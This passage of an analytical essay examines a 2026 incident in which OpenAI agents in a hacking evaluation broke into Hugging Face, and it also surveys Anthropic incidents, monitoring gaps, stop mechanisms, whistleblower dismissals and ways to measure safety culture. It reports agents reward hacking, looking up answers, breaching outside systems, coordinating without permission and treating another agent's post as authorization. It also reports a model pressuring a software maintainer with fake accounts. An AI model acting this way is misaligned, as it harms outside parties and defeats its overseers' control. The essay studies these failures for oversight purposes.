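On July 19, OpenAI's staff received another security alert, this time about unusual use of credentials. The agents had triggered it by attacking OpenAI's own research systems, activity that played no part in the Hugging Face breach. Staff began stopping the evaluation about five and a half hours after the alert. In the meantime, the agents had gained control of a research cluster and read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for OpenAI's security tools.

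On July 20, responders found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had left in an outside storage account. They contacted Hugging Face, whose investigators had found the same account and one of OpenAI's internal addresses. OpenAI disclosed its involvement on July 21. The discovery was partly luck, because OpenAI would have had no alert to investigate if the agents had left its own systems alone that weekend. Hugging Face might eventually have made the connection itself.

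According to noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*, Hugging Face also failed to combine the signals that several of its security systems produced during the attack, or to give them enough priority. The agents had taken about 17,600 actions, too many to reconstruct by hand, so the investigators used AI to help. AI developers are therefore not the only organizations that fail to connect warnings, although agents that work this fast leave much less time to correct the failure.

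Authority to stop a model is less useful if nobody has a complete list of where it is running. OpenAI took longer to stop the model everywhere than to explain the breach. On July 23, staff reported that they had shut down all work involving that family of models, but on July 29 they found another version still in use and shut it down too.

### OpenAI's account of the misalignment

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) identifies four patterns in the models' behaviour. One is reward hacking, or earning a high score in a way the developer did not intend. The agents looked for ExploitGym's answers online to pass without solving the tasks. Training had taught them that this could work. In one earlier exercise, an agent that was supposed to recreate a software package copied the original instead and received a high reward. Such attempts became more common during a training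 run that contributed to the model.

The agents also rarely gave up. The evaluation had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had solved before the incident. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board, so a task from this group was about 47 times as likely to come up there as any other task. Agents that worked on a problem for longer were also more likely to join the board.

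The agents also communicated with one another without permission, probably because OpenAI had trained them to collaborate in other settings, and they adopted one another's goals. One agent recognized that its task did not cover an attack on Hugging Face, and paused. Within six minutes, another agent posted an instruction to go ahead, and the first agent treated this as authorization. Some agents refused to take part, and a few tried to stop the transfer of private data.

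The effort gained the agents nothing. Most already had the answer they needed but believed the grader would also check how they had found it, which OpenAI's version did not do.

### Technical and organizational causes

| What went wrong | Kind of cause | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Training rewarded agents for cheating | Technical | OpenAI's graders did not catch some of the shortcuts |
| Agents exploited previously unknown software flaws | Technical | Neither OpenAI nor the software's maker knew of them in advance |
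| The evaluation contained tasks that no model had solved | Both | The agents did not stop at a hopeless task, but staff could have removed such tasks or limited the time spent on them |
| On-call staff let the evaluation continue on June 27 | Organizational | They had the alert and had traced its source |
| The leaders of the July 5 response did not know about the message board | Organizational | Other staff did know |
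| Nobody ran OpenAI's reasoning monitors on these evaluations | Mostly organizational | The monitors existed, and OpenAI used them elsewhere |

In its shorter account for general readers, OpenAI admits that weaknesses in how staff responded to early signs and passed them on contributed to the breach. It is slightly less firm in the technical report, where it writes that some of the signals "could have triggered an earlier response" rather than "should" have.

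The last row of the table is the hardest to classify. OpenAI's monitors use AI to examine a model's written reasoning and actions, and alert staff to signs of cheating or escape. Before the breach, OpenAI ran them on many training runs and on most of its internal coding agents, but not on the evaluations that led to the breach. The company later found that its current system would have paged the security team more than a day before the agents entered Hugging Face's systems.

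One could argue that this was a technical failure. OpenAI ran that check on the August version of its monitors, after investigators had learned what to look for, and the early July version might have missed more. The monitors also depend on models writing down what they intend, which these agents did very openly but later ones may not.

The case for an organizational failure is stronger. OpenAI had switched off safeguards that block dangerous actions because it wanted to measure everything the models could do. That is a good reason to remove blocks, but not a monitor that only alerts staff, since such a monitor does not lower a model's score. OpenAI says it had focused its monitoring on coding rather than research. Researchers had therefore already built a useful tool, but the company was not using it on a very capable model running with reduced safeguards.

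Even a working monitor might not have prevented the breach. On June 27, a different tool alerted staff, who correctly identified the source and let the evaluation continue. OpenAI found that another alert on July 9 or 10 would have given staff time to act, but the people on call might have again advised letting the evaluation continue.

### Did the agents act on their own?

News outlets widely reported the breach as the work of machines out of control. One television station's headline reported OpenAI as saying that its technology "acted on its own". Critics thought this account diverted attention from the company's responsibility. In Straight Arrow's *Publicity stunt or Mea Culpa?*, the security expert Marcus Hutchins called OpenAI's July statement "a PR announcement first and a mea culpa second". According to Fried and Sabin, many security experts also argued that basic controls would have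 prevented many of the incidents at AI companies.

A lot of evidence supports the critics. People at OpenAI chose to run the models with reduced safeguards. They gave many agents the same credentials for a service that could reach the internet, and assigned the agents tasks that might have no solution. They let the evaluation continue on June 27 and restarted it on July 7. Limiting what each user can access and keeping systems separate are old rules of computer security, and OpenAI now says they are as vital as ever.

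Kai Chen, a research lead on OpenAI's alignment team, told Fried and Sabin that the incidents happened partly because models had improved faster than the company expected and partly because the company had things of its own to fix. Both explanations can be true. The agents found flaws that nobody knew about, which was hard to foresee, but by June 27 staff had already seen the agents cross boundaries.

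OpenAI has explained the models' conduct in much more detail than the managers'. Only about one of the 38 pages in its technical report covers improving the incident response process. OpenAI has good grounds for not naming the people who were on call, because Reason's just culture protects staff who make honest mistakes. But it could still disclose whether those people had the authority to stop the run, how long they had to decide, and who approved the restart. OpenAI says it is still reviewing these practices.

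### Who may now stop or restart a run

Before the breach, OpenAI had an AI Safety Incident Response Plan, and its *Frontier Governance Framework* of May 2026 included a section on detecting and responding to incidents. In August, the company set out to add rules for misalignment to the response plan.

The new rules will list the kinds of behaviour that staff must escalate, such as attempts to get around a boundary and unauthorized coordination between agents. Under such rules, the team that saw the message board in late May would not have had to judge whether it was important enough to report. The rules will also specify which teams must respond and who may pause a run, end it, isolate a system, notify outsiders or approve a restart. OpenAI was still working out the details in August and did not publish which roles would hold these powers.

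It also requires monitoring for all training and evaluation in which a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol (one of the two models involved in the breach) uses tools. The system is meant to notify staff within 30 minutes of detecting something worrying, and the most severe alerts page them at any hour. Responders can end the activity immediately, and they are expected to pause it if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

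In June, staff in effect judged whether the activity was serious enough to justify stopping, but under the new rule they judge whether the alert is false. The June 27 alert was true, so if OpenAI had placed it in the most severe category, staff would have been expected to pause the evaluation even if they thought the activity was harmless. The rule's effect therefore depends heavily on who sets the categories.

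The rule will sometimes interrupt harmless work. If one in 50 severe alerts is real, and staff can dismiss only half of the false ones within 30 minutes, they will pause about 25 runs for each real problem they catch. If each pause lasts three hours, that is about 75 hours of interrupted work, compared with the two weeks for which OpenAI paused training in August. The rule seems worthwhile on these numbers, but managers may be tempted to relax it because the interruptions come first and they don't see the incidents it prevents.

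日本時事新聞 reports that within a month, on September 20, an agent in training got past its isolation and sent questions to an outside chatbot. Monitors detected this within 15 minutes, and a person started checking three minutes later. But OpenAI took about two and a half hours to stop the work, around five times as long as the rule allows for a severe alert. OpenAI may not have classified the alert as severe, although its own example of a severe alert is the violation of a critical security boundary.

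OpenAI was much more careful about restarting after the September escape than it had been in July. In July, it resumed its hacking evaluations two days after opening the security incident. After the September escape, it stopped training and evaluating its most capable models until October 1, while staff investigated and added two independent barriers. This is only one case, but it suggests that OpenAI had improved its decisions about restarting more than how quickly it stopped.

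### What the November overview adds

OpenAI's November overview, *Managing frontier AI risk*, describes different safeguards for three stages: research, use by its own staff, and release to outsiders. A model can move to the next stage only after a safety review of both the model and its safeguards. In research, the company relies mainly on isolation and monitoring because it does not think alignment alone can yet prevent harm. This approach follows the ongoing-management view, at least for models still in training.

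OpenAI's *Control Room* explains how the 35-second stop works. A central system records the company's research uses of its models and can halt any of them. The record should make it harder to overlook a version of a model, as staff did until July 29. The system acts on the machinery that produces the model's output, so researchers do not have to build a stop function into each program. If Control Room itself fails, that output stops too.

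In September, though, the 35 seconds would have made little difference, because nearly all the delay came before anyone decided to stop. The automatic halt is more useful in such a case because nobody has to make a decision when monitors detect that a model has reached the internet. Staff will still have to judge less obvious warnings, such as a strange note in a shared folder.

OpenAI now investigates every safeguard failure, even harmless ones. Under a procedure from September, any employee can propose that the company publish an incident. OpenAI aims to publish simple cases within six business days and those needing minor investigation within twelve, but complex cases involving other companies can take longer. If staff disagree about publication, the Safety Advisory Group decides, and employees who disagree with its decision can appeal to senior leaders. These rules resemble Reason's idea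 of a reporting culture, and they will work only if employees trust them.

OpenAI's September guidelines on safety cases for training cover operating practices and the investigation of misalignment incidents as well as technical safeguards. If developers follow them, a plan to continue a training run will have to include evidence about both the model and how people respond to problems. OpenAI acknowledges that all this has taken staff away from other work.

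### Anthropic's incidents

Anthropic also had failures that summer. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5 and other models gained unauthorized access to outside systems during hacking tests. A misunderstanding between Anthropic and a testing partner had left the test environment connected to the internet. This organizational failure came first, so the models did not have to break out of the environment.

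Anthropic still counted the models' actions as misaligned. When researchers edited a record of one test to make it clearer that the targets were real, Mythos 5 acknowledged that real harm was more likely but continued to attack. But Anthropic judged these incidents narrow. Each involved a single copy of Claude that kept to its exercise, did not work with other agents and did not conceal its actions, and in some cases the model tried to stop. OpenAI's agents had coordinated across separate evaluations, which made their breach much harder to contain.

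Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026) reported that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, including some run by US government agencies, both in evaluations and in the company's own work. In most cases the model had worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Anthropic called the impact minimal but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations. *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (October 2026) covered a July test in which the UK AI Security Institute had given Mythos 5 internet access. The model had submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. Anthropic called this "a severe form of dishonesty".

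One of the website incidents took about two months to come to light. In July, Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip about unsolved murders to a Philadelphia police website. The site marked the tip as spam, so it probably did little harm, but the police called the delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable", according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (October 2026). OpenAI took nine days to connect its agents to a far more serious breach. The comparison is unfair to Anthropic in one respect, because a single web form submission is much harder to notice than an attack on a company's servers. But that also means developers will find such incidents only if they look for them.

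Anthropic has since built a detector, described in *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, that works faster than a person on call. It watches for a model that aggressively probes its test environment, tries to escape or unexpectedly gets internet access. The detector then blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a human, so nobody has to argue for stopping the work first. On June 27, such a system could have ended the agents' run regardless of what the on-call staff thought of the alert.

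It would not necessarily have caught the false tip, because a model that staff have deliberately allowed online can fill in a form without escaping. OpenAI's monitoring requirement has a similar gap, because it applies only to models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, and Haiku 4.5 is one of Anthropic's smaller, older models. A weak model with access to a police website can still waste a detective's time, although companies have good reason to watch their most capable models first.

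## Can AI companies keep safety staff and hear their concerns?

OpenAI's new escalation rules will work only if its employees can recognize a warning, have time to look into it and expect a fair hearing when they report it. Since 2024, several prominent safety staff have resigned from OpenAI or lost their jobs, and their complaints concern all three conditions. Anthropic has lost critical researchers too. People who leave in a dispute are not a representative sample of staff, but their accounts are among the few inside accounts that outsiders can read.

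### Experience and time to think

A company can keep hiring safety staff and still be short of experience. If a workforce doubles every year and nobody leaves, half the employees at any time have been there for less than a year, and only about 9% for more than three and a half years. David Robinson, who resigned from OpenAI in October 2026 after three and a half years, said he was "among the longest-tenured employees at the company". Long-serving colleagues remember why a rule exists and which odd test results turned out to matter. Aircraft carrier crews manage with rapid turnover, but only because they train constantly.

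At OpenAI, Robinson led the drafting of the current Preparedness Framework and oversaw the safety reports for 12 frontier model launches. In an essay for The Atlantic, Robinson wrote of never having met a colleague there who had experience keeping aircraft, nuclear reactors or the financial system safe, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026). Robinson wants AI companies to learn from such people, writing that "AI companies don't know how – but other people do" (quoted in Constantin, *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards*, 2026).

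One of the failures before the Hugging Face breach was a poor handover between two groups of responders. Nuclear plants and airlines have long experience of passing information from one shift to the next. Someone who has run those handovers could help an AI company without knowing much about AI, although they would not know how to tell whether a model is hiding its intentions.

Robinson also complained that staff were "so busy sprinting that we seldom had the chance to consider big changes". Hiring more people does not automatically solve this. If a company uses each new evaluator to test models faster, it may launch them sooner while staff stay just as busy and have no time to ask whether they are running the right tests. A manager who wants that question answered has to set aside time for it and protect that time when a launch is late.

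Robinson also argued that OpenAI's method of releasing products, finding problems and then improving safeguards guarantees periodic failures, which will grow as models become more capable. Because staff had so little room to change this, Robinson concluded that stronger incentives for safety must come partly from outside the company.

OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri replied that the company pauses training or holds models back when it needs to slow down. Pusateri also listed stronger security, better monitoring and more work with outside evaluators. Constantin noted that OpenAI shelved the launch of a version of Astra that same week after the model failed its safety tests, which supports part of the reply. But Pusateri did not address staff workload or the lack of people from other hazardous industries. Robinson may not have met the specialists OpenAI employs, and the company could settle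 that point by publishing how many of its safety staff have worked in those industries.

### Standing with decision-makers

Experienced safety staff with time to think still achieve little if managers can ignore them. Jan Leike, then OpenAI's head of alignment, made this complaint when he resigned in May 2024. *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized 'shiny products' over AI safety* (Goldman and Kahn, 2024) reported his view that safety culture had lost out to new products. His team had also struggled at times to get enough computing power for its experiments, although OpenAI had publicly promised the team a fifth of what the company had secured by mid-2023. The team had well-known leaders and an official mission, but it still depended on others for resources.

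The influence of safety staff can also depend on very few people. Obsolete's *Top OpenAI Catastrophic Risk Official Steps Down Abruptly* cites an anonymous former senior employee who said that Aleksander Mądry, whom OpenAI moved to other work in 2024, had at one point been the only person in a safety role there with real power. If this single source is right, OpenAI lost much of its safety staff's influence by reassigning him, even though the headcount barely changed.

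Staff may also lose influence over what the company publishes. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told Fortune (2024) that communications and lobbying staff had gained more say over which research was fit to publish, and described a "chilling effect" on people who studied the risks of highly capable AI. Miles Brundage, another early safety employee, cited limits on publishing as one reason for leaving. A company can legitimately keep some research secret, such as details that would help attackers. But if lobbyists can hold back an embarrassing finding, outsiders can't check it, and researchers learn that such findings are unwelcome.

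In July 2026 OpenAI merged its safety and research organizations under Mia Glaese, who became vice president of research and safety. Johannes Heidecke, the head of safety systems since 2024, left, and Saachi Jain became interim head. Mark Chen, the chief research officer, told WIRED that the merger would give safety work "an earlier and more direct role" in decisions about models, products and launches. The argument is serious because a safety team that first sees a model a week before its launch can do little more than object to the launch.

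The drawback is that the person responsible for safety now also answers for research progress. Stan (2026), in *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits*, pointed out that OpenAI had placed safety under a research leader for the second time in less than two years. OpenAI would need someone other than Glaese to serve as the independent risk executive that the EU's code of practice asks for.

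At the end of July, the company also divided the preparedness team's work among existing teams. Whether or not that amounted to disbanding the team, safety staff got new reporting lines in the same month as a serious security incident. News of the merger came out on July 10, and the agents broke into Hugging Face the next day. No public evidence connects the two events, but a reorganization leaves some people unsure whom to call. A company could reduce that risk by postponing reorganizations until it has closed any open security incidents.

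### Who expects punishment for speaking up?

Psychological safety is a team's shared expectation that nobody will be punished or humiliated for admitting a mistake, asking a question or raising an objection. It differs from Reason's just culture, which concerns how managers actually treat people who report errors. Managers can treat everyone fairly and still have frightened staff, for instance if they dismiss someone for a good reason but never explain it.

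In *Learning from Mistakes Is Easier Said Than Done* (1996), Amy Edmondson, a scholar of organizations at Harvard, compared drug errors in eight hospital units with what the nurses said about their teams. She expected the better-led teams to make fewer errors, but investigators had recorded more errors in those units. An observer who did not know the error rates then visited the units and ranked them by how openly people discussed mistakes. The more open units generally had more recorded errors.

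The likely explanation is that nurses in the open units told investigators about errors that nurses elsewhere hid. Eight units are too few to establish this firmly, and the study could not measure errors that nobody detected. But the pattern was similar in the VA hospitals, where better staff ratings for openness went with more reported safety events. An AI company should therefore be careful about concluding that its models have improved when reports of strange model behaviour fall. Staff may have stopped reporting it, which is more likely if a colleague has just lost a job after raising concerns.

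### Three dismissals at OpenAI

Around the start of October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety employees: Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Korbak had been the main technical contact for METR during the investigation of the Hugging Face breach, and Balesni had also worked on it. Wang had helped lead the company's work on safety cases.

OpenAI said that the three safety researchers it fired had broken clear policies on handling sensitive information, and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). The company told Fortune that it had found a pattern of misconduct with several violations. It did not say what information the employees had mishandled or who had received it.

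Korbak, Wang and Balesni give their own account in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, an open letter to the bodies that oversee safety at OpenAI. They deny leaking information to the press about a new model design that would be harder to monitor. They write that Korbak tried to follow policies on outside contacts that the company was still developing during the investigation. They also write that Balesni was working with other companies on keeping models monitorable, and had kept managers informed and removed sensitive details before sharing documents. According to the letter, Wang had access to an executive's email for recruiting and asked the IT department to remove it once it was no longer needed, but IT failed to do so. After opening a sensitive message by accident, Wang reported it to the executive within minutes.

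OpenAI and the employees it fired disagree about whether the dismissals were connected to METR. Korbak said that OpenAI gave the way Korbak had communicated with METR as the reason for the dismissal, aloud but not in writing. *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) reports that OpenAI did not link the dismissals to METR. Balesni thinks OpenAI fired them for putting safety ahead of its short-term interests. *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (Huo, 2026) reports that they believe they were punished for being outspoken.

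Outsiders cannot tell who is right without knowing which written rule each person broke, whether managers had approved the contacts, and whether other employees had done the same and kept their jobs. Joshua Achiam, who had been OpenAI's chief futurist until he left in July, argued that safety researchers should not have unlimited freedom to disclose technical secrets, but that the type of information they were accused of mishandling matters a great deal. That seems right. Sharing a model's design with a rival would justify dismissal at most companies, while giving an invited investigator slightly too much detail might justify a warning.

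OpenAI may have good reasons for saying little. Employers seldom discuss dismissals in public, and an AI company has to protect its secrets from criminals and foreign governments. But colleagues who don't understand a dismissal draw their own conclusions. Korbak and colleagues write that if conduct that was normal last month can now get people fired, everyone is "left guessing where the line is". Under Reason's just culture, everyone knows in advance which conduct will bring sanctions. OpenAI could meet that standard without revealing anything about the three by publishing its rules for working with outside evaluators and asking the board's safety committee to check whether managers had applied them consistently.

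The letter also asked OpenAI to keep its promise to give outside assessors close access, and to avoid changes that would make its models' reasoning harder to monitor. The three feared that OpenAI would use their dismissal as an excuse to end its work with METR. It had not done so by mid-November, when it named METR as one of four embedded assessors in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026). The fear among staff is harder for outsiders to assess, because people who are afraid to speak are unlikely to tell a reporter that they are.

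### Is open dissent a bad sign?

In September 2026 Jacob Coxon, who had worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned from Anthropic and warned that AI could cause human extinction. Coxon accused the two companies of "gambling with our lives", a phrase Bot Mutiny repeats. Some colleagues publicly shared the worry about extinction. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, personally estimated a more than 10% chance of extinction within a decade but judged current models low-risk, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #81* (September 2026).

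Other researchers had resigned earlier in the year. Entrepreneur's *AI Researchers Are Quitting OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026) described two departures in the same week of February and treated them as part of a conflict between safety and revenue. But people have left these companies for quite different reasons:

| Person | Company and date | Stated concern |
|---|---|---|
| Jan Leike | OpenAI, May 2024 | Products took priority over safety |
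| Miles Brundage | OpenAI, October 2024 | Limits on publishing, among other reasons |
| Mrinank Sharma | Anthropic, February 2026 | The difficulty of letting values govern actions, with no specific complaint |
| Zoë Hitzig | OpenAI, February 2026 | Advertising plans and the possible manipulation of users |
| Jacob Coxon | Anthropic, September 2026 | Neither company was acting responsibly |
| David Robinson | OpenAI, October 2026 | Too little care, under constant pressure to launch |

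Hitzig's objection to advertising gives little information about how OpenAI trains its models, and Sharma's letter is too vague to be evidence of a particular failure. Leike's and Robinson's complaints are stronger evidence because they are specific and similar, even though the two left more than two years apart. Both said that launches crowded out safety work at the company.

Some commenters think money explains the resignations. After Robinson left OpenAI, one proposed that anyone who quits an AI company for reasons of conscience should disclose how many shares they own and how many they have sold. This information would help readers, but it would not settle whether the person's criticism is true. Someone who has already made a fortune has less to lose by being honest, and a colleague who stays quiet may have just as much money at stake.

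Public disagreement can also be a sign of a healthy safety culture. Hubinger could give an alarming figure while leading a team at Anthropic, and Korbak and colleagues mention that 394 OpenAI employees signed a petition called Pacing the Frontier. Few would have signed if employees feared retaliation. But signing with hundreds of others is safer than objecting alone to a particular launch, so the petition is weaker evidence that an evaluator could tell a manager a model was not ready.

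The Challenger launch went ahead despite the engineers' open objections, which shows that debate alone does not make an organization safe. An outsider judging an AI company's culture should therefore look at what happens after someone objects. It is a good sign if managers answer with evidence, sometimes change the plan, and later promote people who disagreed. If people have to repeat the same objection for years or resign before anyone responds, that is a bad sign.

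### Should concerned staff stay or leave?

On October 8, 2026, the day the three former OpenAI employees published their letter, the deep learning pioneer Yoshua Bengio published *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*.

The case for this advice is strong. Safety research often makes models more useful, so it can help a company release a more powerful one sooner. Well-known safety researchers also reassure customers and regulators, even if their managers ignore them. Staff who stay have shares, friendships and careers that depend on the company's success, and these can slowly change which risks they find acceptable. People can speak more freely after they leave, and governments and outside evaluators need people who know how frontier models work.

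The best argument for staying is that the company will probably build the model anyway, and its own staff see the dangers first. OpenAI could not have identified Astra's Critical hacking ability without people who knew how to test for it. Departures also change who remains. Suppose four of a team's ten evaluators would object to a risky release. If three of them resign and the company replaces them with people who would not object, only one objector is left. Korbak and colleagues supported staying even after losing their jobs, urging those still at OpenAI to keep holding it to its mission.

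Robinson seems to have found both arguments persuasive. Robinson wrote that "Perhaps I should have stayed and fought" for deeper changes in staffing and culture, but that nobody had time to make them.

Whether staff should stay or leave depends on what they can do in the job. An evaluator who sees new models early, can object in writing and can reach the board probably does more good by staying. A researcher who mainly makes models more capable, or whose warnings go unanswered, has much more reason to leave. Where people go also matters. Leike moved from OpenAI to Anthropic and continued to work on alignment there. This kept his expertise in the field, but Bengio's advice would rule out moving to another frontier company.

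Employees have more power when they act together. In November 2023, after OpenAI's board removed Sam Altman as chief executive, more than 700 of the company's roughly 770 employees threatened to leave, and Altman was back within five days. They used their power to reverse a board decision rather than to delay a model, but the episode shows how much an AI company depends on people it cannot quickly replace. A far smaller group of essential staff could probably delay a launch if they all refused to work on it.

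### Legal protection and internal channels

California's SB 53 protects employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. It forbids AI developers to retaliate against them for reporting a violation of SB 53 or a specific and substantial danger arising from a catastrophic risk. If an employee shows that such a report contributed to their dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway.

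Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel for reporting concerns. They must send monthly updates to the person who made a report and inform directors and officers, except anyone accused in the report, at least once a quarter. These deadlines make it harder for a manager to ignore a warning.

The protection applies only to reports made to California's attorney general, federal authorities, a manager, or a colleague with authority to investigate or correct the problem. It does not cover talking to METR or a journalist, although other laws may apply. The dispute over Korbak's dismissal concerns this kind of contact with an outside evaluator. As evaluators gain nearly as much access as employees, companies and lawmakers will have to decide what staff may tell evaluators without asking permission each time.

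The EU's general whistleblower directive has covered breaches of the AI Act since August 2026. It protects people who report to the authorities and, in some circumstances, people who go public, for example when the public interest is in imminent danger.

Employees may also face pressure not to speak up, despite the reporting channels that OpenAI and Anthropic have set up under their own rules. Until May 2024, OpenAI asked departing employees to promise never to criticize the company or risk losing shares they had already earned. It dropped the practice after the journalist Kelsey Piper revealed it in Vox.

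In late October, twenty Democrats in the US House of Representatives wrote to Altman about the three dismissals. They asked OpenAI to protect whistleblowers and to keep its pause on models in place until independent oversight exists, according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI whistleblowers and 'a slew of cybersecurity incidents'*. The letter does not bind the company, but it makes another unexplained dismissal riskier.

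Even a much stronger law would not cover many of the most useful warnings. When an internal team at OpenAI saw agents using a message board in late May, the agents had not yet harmed anyone outside the company, and the team may not have suspected anything close to a catastrophe. An employee who mentions something odd like this may have no legal protection, and probably isn't thinking about the law. Whether the employee mentions it depends mostly on how the manager reacted the last time somebody raised a small problem that turned out to be nothing.

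## Can organizational capacity be measured?

Outsiders can count severe incidents, but these are so rare that a company with a perfect record may still be dangerous. Outsiders also cannot see how a manager reacts to a small false alarm. Funders and regulators therefore have to rely on less direct evidence: staff surveys, companies' written safety frameworks, the findings of outside auditors, and how quickly and thoroughly people respond to warnings.

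### Why a clean record proves little

Suppose that a company completes 20 training runs without a severe incident. Assume that each run carries the same probability of an incident, p, and that the result of one run has no effect on the others. The chance of 20 clean runs in a row is then (1 − p)²⁰. The highest rate that is still compatible with this record, at 95% confidence, is the one that would produce it only 5% of the time:

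(1 − p)²⁰ = 0.05

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/20) ≈ 0.139

The true rate could therefore be as high as about 14%. To bring that limit down to 1%, the company would need 299 clean runs in a row, which would take about fifty years at six runs a year.

Clean records are just as unhelpful for comparing companies. If one company has a 2% risk of an incident per run and another has a 6% risk, the safer one has a 67% chance of completing 20 runs without an incident. The more dangerous one has a 29% chance, so it will often have an equally clean record.

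The calculation also makes the company look safer than the evidence supports. Runs that share staff, monitors and training methods are not independent, so 20 of them provide less information than the formula assumes. A run from two years ago may not be comparable with one involving a much more capable model. A clean record also means only that nobody has found an incident. If the company detects only half of its severe incidents, the limit doubles to about 28%.

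An organization can miss incidents when it searches its own records, as Anthropic did in 2026. In July, the company disclosed three cases in which Claude had gained unauthorized access to outside systems. Staff had found them by searching about 141,000 transcripts, the records of what a model did during a task. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the search missed some transcripts from tests that also had internet access. Staff discovered these in August, while collecting material to share with METR, and found among them a fourth incident, from January.

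Smaller failures are more common, so they provide more data. METR's *Frontier Risk Report* of May 2026 documented 44 incidents in which AI agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. But a company that searches harder will find more such incidents, so ranking companies by number of incidents could put the most honest one last. In Edmondson's study, the more open hospital units likewise recorded more drug errors.

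### What staff surveys can and cannot predict

A survey measures safety climate, which is what staff say about safety at the time. It is useful as a warning only if the answers help predict what happens afterwards.

Some of the best evidence comes from US nuclear power. Stephanie Morrow and co-authors (2014) surveyed workers at 63 sites, nearly all those in operation, and compared the answers with measures of each site's performance. Sites where staff rated the safety culture more highly tended to perform better over the same period, but the evidence of a link with later performance was weaker. A funder would care most about later performance, because the same-period link could arise from staff lowering their ratings after a bad inspection.

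Researchers could not easily repeat this study with AI companies, because there are too few of them. With 63 sites, a correlation of about 0.25 (on a scale from −1 to 1) is statistically significant at the usual 5% level. With 12 companies, the correlation would have to be about 0.58, which is much stronger than researchers usually find between attitudes and accidents. A company could instead compare its own teams, if it has several dozen of them and records near misses in the same way for each.

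Stian Antonsen (2009) describes a case in which a survey failed to reveal safety problems. In November 2004, gas escaped from a well beneath Snorre A, a Norwegian oil and gas platform in the North Sea. Nobody died, but the gas could have ignited and destroyed the platform. In the survey, conducted before the incident, staff had described safety on the platform very positively. Investigators later found that people had broken procedures and assessed risks poorly, and that managers had been too little involved.

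Hindsight may explain part of the difference, since investigators who know something went wrong look for faults. The evidence also comes from only one platform. But the staff could have answered the survey honestly and still missed the danger. People who have worked around a procedure for years may no longer think of the workaround as unsafe. This normalization of deviance can raise a survey score while making an accident more likely.

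Managers can also raise the score without improving anything. They can hint at the answers they want, hold the survey just after a popular announcement, or report results for teams so small that members fear being identified. The score can also rise when critics leave, even if nobody intends it. Suppose seven members of a team rate its safety at 4 out of 5 and three rate it at 2, for an average of 3.4. If the three critics resign, the average rises to 4.0. OpenAI and Anthropic have both lost outspoken critics, so a rising score at either company would be hard to interpret without the views of people who had left.

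Questions about events are harder to manipulate than questions about feelings. Surveyors could ask staff whether anyone on their team had delayed a test for safety reasons in the past three months, and how the manager responded. If an outside organization collected the answers and included people who had recently left, staff would have less reason to fear that a manager might identify them.

### Scores for written frameworks

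Outsiders can assess a company's published rules without its permission. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scores the frameworks of twelve companies against 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as aviation, nuclear power and finance. The criteria cover how a company identifies risks, how it analyses them, what it does about them, and who is responsible. For each company and criterion, the study gives a score, quotations from the framework and the reasons for the score, so readers can check the judgments.

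The twelve companies scored low overall, with a median of 18%. Anthropic scored highest at 34% and Cohere lowest at 8%. The median score for having a dedicated executive risk officer was zero, and seven companies scored zero on internal audit. On one part of risk culture, eight companies scored 10% or less, while NVIDIA, much better known for its chips than its AI models, scored highest at 75%.

Stelling and colleagues also calculated that a company matching the best practice among the twelve companies on every criterion would score 54% overall and 75% for governance, where the median was only 20%. It is encouraging that companies could improve their governance scores a great deal by adopting commitments their competitors have already made. But a company could also game the score by copying the wording of those commitments without changing what its staff do.

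Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that written commitments may not reflect practice, and that they scored whether a commitment was present rather than how good it was. Their scores could therefore be too low for a company with an experienced risk team that its framework doesn't mention, or too high for one that promises to encourage dissent but whose managers ignore it. At the time of the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI had a framework, an advisory group and an incident response plan. A reader could not have learned from these documents that staff who knew about the agents' message board would not tell the people leading the response.

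The results also depend on the choice of criteria. All six researchers did the study at SaferAI, a nonprofit, and measured companies against a standard that three of them had helped write. Another group could reasonably give more weight to drills or the power to stop a run. Some of the frameworks, including Anthropic's, have also changed since the study.

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns to reduce the dangers of advanced AI, publishes an AI Safety Index that grades companies on their documents and on such things as their safety research, test results and treatment of whistleblowers. In the December 2025 edition, Anthropic and OpenAI each received a C+, Google DeepMind received a C, and the other five companies received a D or lower. These broad grades help distinguish companies that make some effort from those that make very little, but they are less useful for comparing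 the leaders and don't show which part of an organization is weak.

These scores are most useful for checking whether a company's commitments are specific enough to tell if it has broken them. Many frameworks don't meet even that standard. Stelling and colleagues found that most companies use phrases such as "may consider" for major steps like pausing development. Replacing such a phrase with a named decision-maker and a deadline gives an auditor something to verify.

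### How much confidence an audit can give

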